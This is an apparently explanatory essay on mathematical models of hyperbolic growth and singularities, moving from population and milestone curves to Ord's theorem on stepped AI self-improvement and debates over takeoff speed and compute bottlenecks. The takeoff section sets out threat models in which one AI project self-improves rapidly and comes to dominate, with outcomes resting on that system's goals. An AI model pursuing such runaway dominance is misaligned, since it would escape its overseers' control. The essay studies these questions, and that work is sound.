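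A simplified version takes two lines. Let T be the level of technology and P the population. If each person adds equally to progress, the percentage growth rate of technology is gP, where g is a constant. If the land can support a population proportional to T, then P grows at the same percentage rate as T, and

dP/dt = gP^2.

The loop gives the growth equation with r = 2, the exponent that von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

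Kremer also looked for evidence that did not depend on the curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the joined continents of Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people mean more ideas, the largest of these regions should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them. The ranking around 1500 fits this prediction, with Europe, Asia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. But four regions make a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. Population size alone also cannot explain why inventions came in bursts from particular places, such as ancient Greece, Song-dynasty China and industrial England, while far larger populations elsewhere invented little.

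In the twentieth century, the loop broke at the link from technology to population. People kept having ideas and technology kept improving, but richer people stopped having more children, so better technology no longer produced a proportionally larger population. Kremer's fuller model includes this change and avoids the singularity. AI that could do research might restore the link, because a richer society could build more of it whether or not people had more children.

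Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the same r = 2 by treating growth as the combination of existing things. A population of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, or roughly N²/2, and if a fixed share of the pairs produces something new in each period, growth is hyperbolic. This reasoning suits ideas better than births, since doubling the population does not double the number of children each woman has.

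Their patent data show that technology need not grow hyperbolically either, and that the pattern of growth depends on the measure. The number of US patents rose very steeply until about 1860 and has grown roughly exponentially since. The number of distinct codes that officials use to classify the patented technologies rose linearly up to 1980.

### Kurzweil's milestones on a hyperbola

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, which plots the shrinking gaps between major milestones, also has a curve of this kind behind it. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, replaced each gap with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, so a gap of a hundred years becomes a rate of 0.01. He used the physicist Theodore Modis's list of 27 milestones, the basis for one version of the chart, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet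 and the sequencing of the human genome.

The curve that fits best is

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t).

By this formula, milestones came about once per thousand years in the year 29 and about once per century in 1829. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil printed a picture of a mathematical singularity a few pages after the chart without noticing that the two curves have the same shape.

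Korotayev then repeated the exercise with a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and used none of the same sources. The two lists barely match for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, but Panov's gives almost the same formula, 1.886/(2027 − t). Korotayev takes the similarity of the two formulas to each other and to the 1960 population curve as a sign that a simple law has governed the growth of complexity on Earth for billions of years.

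The agreement is less surprising than it looks, because Kelly's point about Benjamin Franklin applies to both lists. Modis and Panov compiled them shortly after 2000 and knew far more about recent events than about remote ones. The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation, but this close fit barely constrains the date. For a milestone a million years ago, moving the singularity by thirty years changes the expected rate by 0.003%. Only the last few entries can show whether the date is 2029 or 2129, and their importance is the hardest to judge.

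Bellina and colleagues add that Korotayev's comparison with population mixes two different processes. In the population equation the number of people goes to infinity, whereas in the milestone equation the rate of new milestones does, and their running total rises much more slowly, as a logarithm. The two curves share a shape and a date, but they explain them differently. Their model for milestones lets any number of existing elements combine, while their model for population allows only pairs.

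Taken literally, the formula for Modis's list implies about five milestones between 2000 and November 2026, each on a par with the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and a current rate of about one a year. Population counts could refute the Doomsday equation, but no agreed test can decide whether these milestones have happened, because the compiler of a list chooses which events are important enough to include.

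### After the date

At t = 2, the worked example A = 1/(1 − t) gives −1, but this value does not describe anything that grew from the starting value of 1, because that solution exists only up to t*. Von Foerster's formula gives no real number after its date, because it would require a fractional power of a negative number. Mathematicians can restart the equation after t*, but they would have to supply a new starting value, which nothing before t* determines.

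So we can't learn from the equation whether the singularity has a far side. Bellina and colleagues note that a version that moves in discrete steps stays finite at every step, and the economist David Roodman's version with random shocks gives a range of dates instead of a single one. Those who keep the smooth equation have interpreted its date in two ways.

Physicists usually treat an infinite value as a sign that an equation has left out some factor that will take over before the infinity arrives. World population did depart from its hyperbola before the predicted date. The infinity doesn't show whether a plateau, a collapse or slower growth will follow, but it does set a deadline for the change. However well the hyperbola had fitted population until then, it had to fail by about 2026. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so it sets no such deadline. A careful reader in 1960 could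 have inferred from the hyperbola that the pattern of human reproduction would change within a lifetime, though not how it would change.

The other reading is that t* is the approximate date of a change of regime, after which different rules apply. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette argued for this in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001). They fitted population and economic data and obtained a critical date of 2052, plus or minus ten years. They reasoned that because real systems are finite and meet friction, the spike in the equation becomes a rounded hump. They knew that population growth had already peaked around 1970, and argued that the world had already entered the transition. Korotayev also rejects Kurzweil's expectation of an enormous acceleration near the singular date. He thinks the late 2020s are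 more likely to be an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow for a long time.

A spinning coin shows that a singularity in an equation can mark a real change of regime, with a settled state after it. As the coin settles on a table, it wobbles faster and faster, and in idealised equations for its motion the rate of wobbling becomes infinite at a finite time. Close to that time, the real coin shudders and lies still. But people know it will end up flat because they have watched coins or know about friction and gravity, not because they can work it out from the formula for the wobble.

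We have only one human history to study, so the regime-change reading cannot base its account of the far side on earlier cases. Korotayev's slowdown is an extra assumption, and the hyperbola would fit the past equally well if a different kind of growth followed. The date is also imprecise. Johansen and Sornette point out that the eighty years between the peak of growth and their critical date are only about 4% of the period they studied. That error is small relative to two thousand years, but it is as long as a human lifetime, and a theory that allows the change to come eighty years early is little help in predicting when it will happen.

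Population offers a direct comparison because several forecasters have described what follows its hyperbolic phase. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko expects population to peak close to the date at which the extended hyperbola would have become infinite, around 2030. The United Nations expects the peak in 2084. Both accept the same historical record of accelerating growth, but their dates are more than fifty years apart. For each country, the UN demographers use the ages of people now alive and assumptions about births, deaths and migration, none of which appear in the hyperbola.

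## Self-improvement in steps: when it can and cannot reach a singularity

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, could form a loop like the one between people and ideas in Kremer's model. Several recent models of this loop use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A now stands for the ability or efficiency of AI. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that a singularity is harder to reach than these models imply, because improvements arrive in steps and every step takes time.

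An exponent above 1 can arise even if research gets harder as it advances. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, technology A improves at the speed

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive because people find the easiest ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But suppose the researchers are AI systems, and A is the efficiency with which computers run them. A fixed stock of computing power C then supports CA researchers. Putting L = CA into the equation gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

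Ord points out that such a model describes a growing workforce of equally clever researchers, so the explosion is in the amount of labour. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer.

### The condition for infinity in finite time

Ord replaces the power A^r with an unspecified function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A0 to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

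t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to ∞.

A reaches infinity at that date if this integral is finite, and never does otherwise. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to be positive at every level above A0, because growth would otherwise stop on the way. With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral equals 1, which matches the hyperbola 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. With f(A) = A and the same start, the time needed to reach level A is ln A, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

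When f(A) is a power of A, all super-exponential growth reaches infinity at a date. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A ln A.

Here the percentage growth rate is ln A, which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A ln A) is ln(ln A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. The solution is A0^(e^t), a double exponential. Starting from 2, A squares every 0.69 units of time, reaching 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. The first three doublings take 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units. Later doublings become arbitrarily short, but the total time they take is still infinite.

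The table gives the time that three kinds of growth need to reach various levels from a start at 2.

| Level | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A ln A | dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 0.499 |
| 1 million | 13.1 | 3.0 | 0.499999 |
| 10^100 | 229.6 | 5.8 | just under 0.5 |
| infinity | never | never | 0.5 |

A family of functions behaves like the middle column. Multiplying A ln A by ln(ln A) gives a triple exponential, and a further logarithm gives a quadruple one, both without a singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1, as in A(ln A)^1.01, brings the singularity back. The family therefore covers only a very narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

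Economists already call exponential growth a knife-edge case, because r would have to equal exactly 1, and the new strip looks even thinner. Ord replies that this impression comes from assuming that f is a power of A. He can imagine a mechanism that would give A ln A. If A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the others' work, each one's contribution might grow with the logarithm of A. He admits that duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could prevent this.

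Ord worked out this equation and then discovered that Kurzweil had preferred it years earlier. In *SingularityisNear Appendix*, Kurzweil wrote that he could hardly imagine knowledge becoming infinite when matter and energy seem to be limited. He attributed the extra logarithm to a network effect and thought that past trends already matched a double exponential. But finite resources are no reason to prefer his equation to a hyperbola. A quantity that grows at the rate A ln A passes 10^100 in under six units of time, and a finite world could not support that for long either.

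*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how much depends on the choice of growth function. In the model, people improve AI at the pace of Moore's law until it equals them, and AI then takes over the work. For illustration, Kendiukhov sets human intelligence at 100 times AI's starting level, so AI catches up after about ten years. If AI's intelligence, A, then grows at a rate proportional to A², it becomes infinite 2.2 years later, but if the rate is proportional to A ln A, it never does. With the same growth rate at the handover, the A ln A version would take about seven years to go from 100 to 10,000 times the starting level, compared with ten at the pace of Moore's law.

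The first ten years are identical in both versions, so no measurement from that decade could distinguish them. Kendiukhov accepts that the function cannot be identified from current growth. He hopes that AI will begin to speed up research before it matches human ability, which would give some earlier evidence.

### Growth in steps

In a smooth equation, every improvement, however small, immediately speeds up the next. Real feedback takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the noise builds up in steps of that length. Similarly, in AI research, people or machines have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one.

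How long each round of self-improvement takes depends on what AI is improving. Ord suggests seconds for the software that surrounds a model, months for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data), and decades for a new way of printing circuits on chips.

In the stepped version of dA/dt = A², each step adds the square of the current value:

A(n + 1) = A(n) + A(n)².

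Starting from 1, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles at each step. Every value is still finite because it is the sum of two finite numbers, and this holds for any other function f, however fast it grows. If each step takes one unit of time, the stepped version has only reached 2 at t = 1, when the smooth version becomes infinite.

Shorter steps bring the two versions closer together. The middle row of this table uses steps a tenth as long, each with a tenth of the gain.

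| Length of step | Value at t = 1 | Value at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | more than 10^100 |
| smooth growth | infinite | no value |

Growing in steps keeps the middle row from reaching a singularity, but its value still grows so fast that by t = 2 it is far too large to describe anything physical.

A fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on growth is enough to prevent a singularity, even if improvements arrive almost continuously, as they may when AI companies run many projects at once. Ord covers this case with an equation in which the speed of growth at time t depends on A at an earlier time, t − T. During the first period of length T, the speed depends only on values from before the start. Those are finite, so A is still finite when the period ends, and the same reasoning applies to every later period.

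### Ord's theorem

The delay could shrink, because better AI might also complete the loop faster. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born.

Let T(n) be the generation time of the nth trip and ΔA(n) the gain in A that it brings. Ord's theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

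ΣT(n) is finite and ΣΔA(n) is infinite.

The durations of all the trips must add up to a finite total, which Ord calls the Zeno condition because it allows infinitely many steps to fit into a finite time. The gains must add up to infinity, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

If the durations have no finite total, only finitely many trips are complete by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total. If the durations have a finite total and the gains do not, A passes every finite level before that total time has elapsed.

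Exceeding one condition by a large margin cannot make up for narrowly missing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting at 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth trip it has 620 digits. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In his other example, the nth trip takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. The durations add up to about 101 while the gains add up to infinity, so A becomes infinite at about t = 101.

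Whether growth reaches a singularity may have little to do with its speed. A has 620 digits by t = 2.1 in the example without a singularity, whereas in the example with one it has risen by only 19 after a hundred million trips, and the singularity is still about 83 units of time away.

Doubling times cannot replace generation times in the theorem. The sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 has steps of constant length, yet its doubling time falls from 1 to 0.63, 0.36 and 0.18 and continues towards zero, because each step contains more doublings than the one before. Shrinking doubling times show that growth is accelerating, but determining whether it could reach infinity requires the generation times.

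### Solomonoff's halving times

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. In Ord's account of it, AI systems do all the work that keeps Moore's law going. Whenever computers double in speed, the AI systems also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The total is

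2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years,

and at the end of the fourth year computer speed is infinite.

After ten doublings, about a day and a half remains. After twenty, two minutes remain, and the next doubling has to take one minute. In that minute the AI systems would have to design a faster chip, manufacture it and start running on it. Thinking faster shortens the design work, but it doesn't speed up a factory's chemical processes by the same factor. Ord adds that Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and money to continue, while the simple version assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

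Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote a smooth version of this idea. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and assumed that each addition to it multiplies computer speed V by a fixed factor, so that V = e^W. When people add knowledge at a steady pace, W = t and V = e^t, which is Moore's law. When computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, dW/dt = e^W, and the solution is

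W = −ln(1 − t), V = 1/(1 − t).

Computer speed and knowledge, W, both become infinite at t = 1, but W stays small until very close to that time. At t = 0.99, computers are 100 times as fast as at the start, while W is only 4.6. According to Kendiukhov, Moravec considered the assumptions behind the singularity too optimistic.

Ord credits Moravec with also discovering that infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time even if computer speed does not double with each one. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the durations shrink as 1/n² and their total is finite. Being only n times as fast is not enough, because the durations then shrink as 1/n and their total is infinite.

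### Innovation past the supposed date

Bellina and colleagues had already reached a related conclusion about innovation in general. In the stepped form of their population model, the population grows each year by a fixed multiple of its square. This can be calculated for any year, including years after the smooth version has become infinite. They therefore reject the idea that the date of a singularity shows when growth must slow down. In their view, the infinity comes from smoothing out a process that moves in steps, and the equations contain no resource shortage or other limit that could cause a slowdown.

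This weakens the argument that hyperbolic growth must change before the date when its curve reaches infinity, because a process that grows in steps can follow the curve closely for centuries and then continue past that date. It would slow down only for some other reason, as human population growth did.

Their other example, the list of major milestones from the Milky Way to the internet, supports less than they claim. Their fit of the smooth equation puts the singularity at about 2057. In the stepped version, each milestone raises the rate of new ones by 51%, so the gaps after 1970 are about 45, 30 and 20 years, and the milestones fall near 2015, 2045 and 2065. Because 2065 is later than 2057, they conclude that the concept of a singularity does not apply to the stepped model.

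It does apply, by Ord's theorem. Each gap between milestones is about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time, while each milestone adds one to the count. If the series continued, there would be infinitely many milestones by about 2103. The steps postpone the singularity by more than forty years, and would remove it only if the gaps stopped shrinking so fast.

### Infinity in the measure

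A measure can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening to the thing it measures. Ord's example is reliability, which engineers can express as the percentage of correct answers or as the average time between failures. If a system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month, it reaches 100% after ten months. Its average time between failures is then infinite, even though its accuracy rose at a steady rate throughout.

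| Month | Correct answers | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

After t months the system fails at (10 − t)% of its tasks, so the last column equals 100/(10 − t), a hyperbola with a singularity at month ten. The only change in that month is that the system stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind. It can still succeed at 100% of them in month eleven, so this singularity has an ordinary far side.

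Physicists call an infinity of this sort a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained one at the event horizon, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. The description also contains an infinity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes.

Ord suspects that a widely used measure of AI progress has the same property. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in the test at any length without error, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas. Ord also thinks that growth in a measure like this is unlikely to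 bring about an explosion, because the quantity going to infinity is a length of time, not a speed.

A change of measure affects whether growth reaches a singularity only when one measure has a ceiling and the other has none. Other changes can still affect whether progress counts as exponential. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in strength. But a number and its logarithm go to infinity on the same date, so switching between them doesn't change whether or when there is a singularity.

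Even if efficiency can grow without limit on one measure, ability may be limited on another. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Even with unlimited computing power, systems might stay weak at work that is harder to check. In an interview reported by Wiblin (2026), he compared a superintelligent AI fresh from a data centre with a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. He guessed that the AI might need six months to twenty years of experience to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

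### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already extremely short, such as an AI agent repeatedly rewriting the software it runs in. But he expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The slower loops all seem to need some minimum amount of time.

What happens once generation times reach a minimum depends on the gain per trip. If every trip adds the same amount, A rises in a straight line. If every trip adds the same percentage, A grows exponentially. If the percentage itself keeps rising without limit, growth is super-exponential, but still without a singularity. Ord finds the constant percentage quite plausible, and it leads him to this sequence:

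1. AI improves exponentially at a pace that human researchers set.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the loop, so the percentage growth rate rises.
3. The loop stops getting shorter, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and the curve bends into a plateau.

Ord describes the second phase as super-exponential in shape, although the growth rate rises only to a fixed limit. He suggests that a hyperbola might predict events well during that phase, for example while each trip takes 10% less time than the last, but fail afterwards.

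To see how much the minimum matters, suppose the first trip takes six months, each later trip is 10% shorter than the last until trips reach the minimum length, and every trip doubles A. A initially grows roughly fourfold a year.

| Shortest possible trip | Time until trips stop getting shorter | Rise in A by then | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 years | 128-fold | 16-fold |
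| 1 month | 4.2 years | about 260,000-fold | about 4,000-fold |
| 1 day | 5.0 years | about 10^15-fold | about 10^110-fold |

Without a minimum, this loop would reach a singularity after exactly five years. With a minimum of a day, it follows the singular curve almost to the end, and only a ceiling could prevent absurd growth over the following year. With a minimum of three months, it leaves the curve halfway through. The theorem applies to every row, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

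The plateau also comes from an added assumption. To produce it, Ord subtracts a term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels the growth. For exponential growth, the result can be the logistic equation

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where K is the height of the ceiling. He thinks that AI will run into a ceiling of some kind, possibly well below the limits of intelligence itself, so that different intelligence explosions could stop at different levels. If his sequence is right, there is a far side in two stages: a period in which the growth rate has settled, and a later one in which the level has settled too.

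### Proof and judgement

The blow-up condition, the A ln A counterexample and the theorem are mathematical results, but applying them to AI takes judgement. Ord does not prove that generation times have a minimum that matters in practice, that each trip brings the same percentage gain, or that a ceiling exists. He also calls super-exponential growth without a singularity "the default" for a stepped process. Super-exponential growth requires the gain per trip to grow faster than A, but in his sequence of phases the gain is only proportional to A.

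Measurements could support or weaken these judgements, but they could not settle whether a singularity lies ahead. Both conditions in the theorem concern infinite sums, and a finite set of data cannot determine the remaining terms. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but finite at every date. The same three figures could also fit a curve that becomes infinite. Ord proposes that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since no loop can reach a singularity unless these fall towards zero.

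No published reply to the paper seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so its application to AI has had little public scrutiny. In the interview with Wiblin, recorded in July, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one a credible possibility. He thinks much depends on whether AI research mostly needs many small adjustments, which current systems may manage, or rare creative ideas, which they have yet to produce.

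He does not find the absence of a singularity reassuring. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

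## Competing views of how fast AI would take off

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to far exceeding them. Its speed is how long this takes, and its smoothness is whether ability climbs steadily or jumps. Suppose some measure of ability has to rise about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings. If it doubles every month, takeoff lasts ten months and is smooth. If it doubles every year but one discovery multiplies it by eight overnight, takeoff lasts seven years and includes a jump equal to three years of ordinary progress.

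Researchers also disagree about whether takeoff would be local, with one project pulling far ahead of everyone else, or global, with the whole field or the whole economy speeding up together.

### A sudden takeoff in one place

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself could go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or even hours, and that a small team might build it. He argued that a modest change in brain design had already produced an enormous change in ability, since human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and follow much the same plan, yet only people build rockets. He thought an AI could go further by using its improved abilities to redesign itself, whereas people have never been able to use their improved tools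 to redesign their own brains.

His best-known analogy was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite layer by layer. As long as each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, every reaction died out. Although the pile had grown gradually, its behaviour changed at one particular layer, when the average reached 1.0006 and the reaction sustained itself, doubling in strength about every two minutes.

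Hanson replied that projects rarely work in such isolation. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose research group in the 1960s deliberately used its own software to build better software. The group was brilliant and influential, but it did not outgrow the rest of the computer industry, because most of what it needed came from outside and others could copy what it made. Hanson expected AI to depend on many small improvements and a large stock of knowledge, which companies would buy and copy from one another. He expected a dramatic acceleration that the whole world economy would share.

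AI has since developed more as Hanson expected in this respect. The leading systems need vast amounts of data and computing power, and several companies build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by only four months.

But a fixed delay matters more when progress is faster. If the leaders begin to advance ten times as fast, a rival four months behind them is behind by what used to be forty months of progress. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. One project could therefore come to dominate, as Yudkowsky feared, even without a sudden jump in its abilities.

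A sudden local takeoff would be the most abrupt of the proposed transitions, perhaps lasting a single week. What happened next would depend largely on the goals of one system, or of whoever controlled it.

### A fast takeoff without a jump

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At today's growth of about 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history.

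A curve can pass this test and still lead to a singularity. On the hyperbola C/(t* − t), starting eight years before the singular date t*, output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow, although output would become infinite four years after the four-year doubling ended.

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at a task, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before AI that is superb at it, and people will already be using the mediocre kind to speed up research and earn money. The excellent system would then arrive in a world that is already changing quickly. He answered the argument from chimpanzees by saying that evolution did not select them for their ability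 to build a civilisation, so it could have missed large, easy gains that engineers trying to build useful machines would find along the way.

However, world output may be a poor measure of what AI can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow abilities are enough for the feedback loop. A company might therefore have software that far surpasses its best researchers while economic growth still looks ordinary, and Christiano's test would then detect the takeoff late.

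If Christiano is right, the boundary lasts several years, and people living through it could recognise it in ordinary economic statistics. His test does not cover what happens afterwards.

### An explosion in software

Many researchers now think an explosion would begin in software. A better chip requires new factories, which take years to build, but an AI company can put an improved program to work almost immediately. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They assumed that AI could do all AI research, and asked whether progress would then accelerate without more chips.

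The AI workforce would be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current systems.

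Whether so many researchers would produce an explosion depends on λ and β in Jones's research equation. When a fixed stock of computing power C runs all the researchers, the percentage growth rate of AI efficiency A is

(1/A) dA/dt = δC^λ A^(λ − β).

Progress therefore accelerates if λ, the effect of extra researchers, is larger than β, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

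Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which Jones's model rules out. With λ = 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months.

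The table compares these two cases with one on the dividing line and one below it, all starting from the same doubling time.

| λ | β | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.5 months | 12 days | 18 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 2.1 months | 24 days | 22 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.83 | 1 | 7.2 months | 13 months | 81 months |

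In the bottom row, AI still improves a thousandfold in under seven years. The explosion fizzles out in the sense that each doubling takes longer than the last, but there is no ceiling. In the top two rows, improvement would reach infinity in a little over two years or less if nothing intervened. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits will eventually prevent this by bringing λ below β.

### Estimates of the returns

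Nobody can observe λ and β separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce 2.4-fold. He converts both to continuous rates and gets 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

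He compares this result with earlier ones by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and with an earlier study of computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho.

| Estimate of λ/β | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
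| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values favour acceleration, but most of the ranges include 1, so they are compatible with either outcome. Chan and colleagues describe some weaknesses that the estimates share. Most measure the efficiency of training AI, although the number of automated researchers depends on the efficiency of running it. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the ratio too high. But most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and that omission would make the ratio too low. Ho and Whitfill measured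 research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so their result depends on where they drew the field's boundaries.

A deeper problem is that the model treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If this assumption is wrong, adding copies of a mediocre AI will achieve less than the model implies, but making the AI smarter could achieve more.

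In a separate piece that also considers hardware, Forethought puts the chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%. It gives about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80% for one in which AI helps to manufacture more of them. These are the researchers' judgements, and they suggest that the software loop, which is the fastest, is also the least likely to work. Forethought considers acceleration more likely still when all three loops work together.

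On the software-led view, the boundary comes when AI does enough of the research for its own improvements to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. Companies could cross it without any visible jump, since the growth rate would be the same as the day before. Growth would slow once λ fell below β, but no current estimate gives the level at which that would happen.

### Bottlenecks

The equation leaves out everything that research needs besides labour. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of models it released, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If the number of researchers rises a millionfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

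How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose research relies equally on labour and computing, and labour increases a millionfold while computing stays fixed. If the elasticity is 0.5, so that neither input easily replaces the other, output only doubles. If the elasticity is 2, output rises about 250,000-fold.

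Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity in AI research, but the available data supported both answers. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. If AI improves these predictions, small experiments may be enough.

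Another difficulty is that some algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to exploit them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula in which ability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is fixed at 100, ability rises with better algorithms until A reaches 100. After that, however good the algorithms become, ability stays at 10,000 until someone adds more chips. Under this formula, an explosion driven only by better algorithms would level off at a point set by the hardware.

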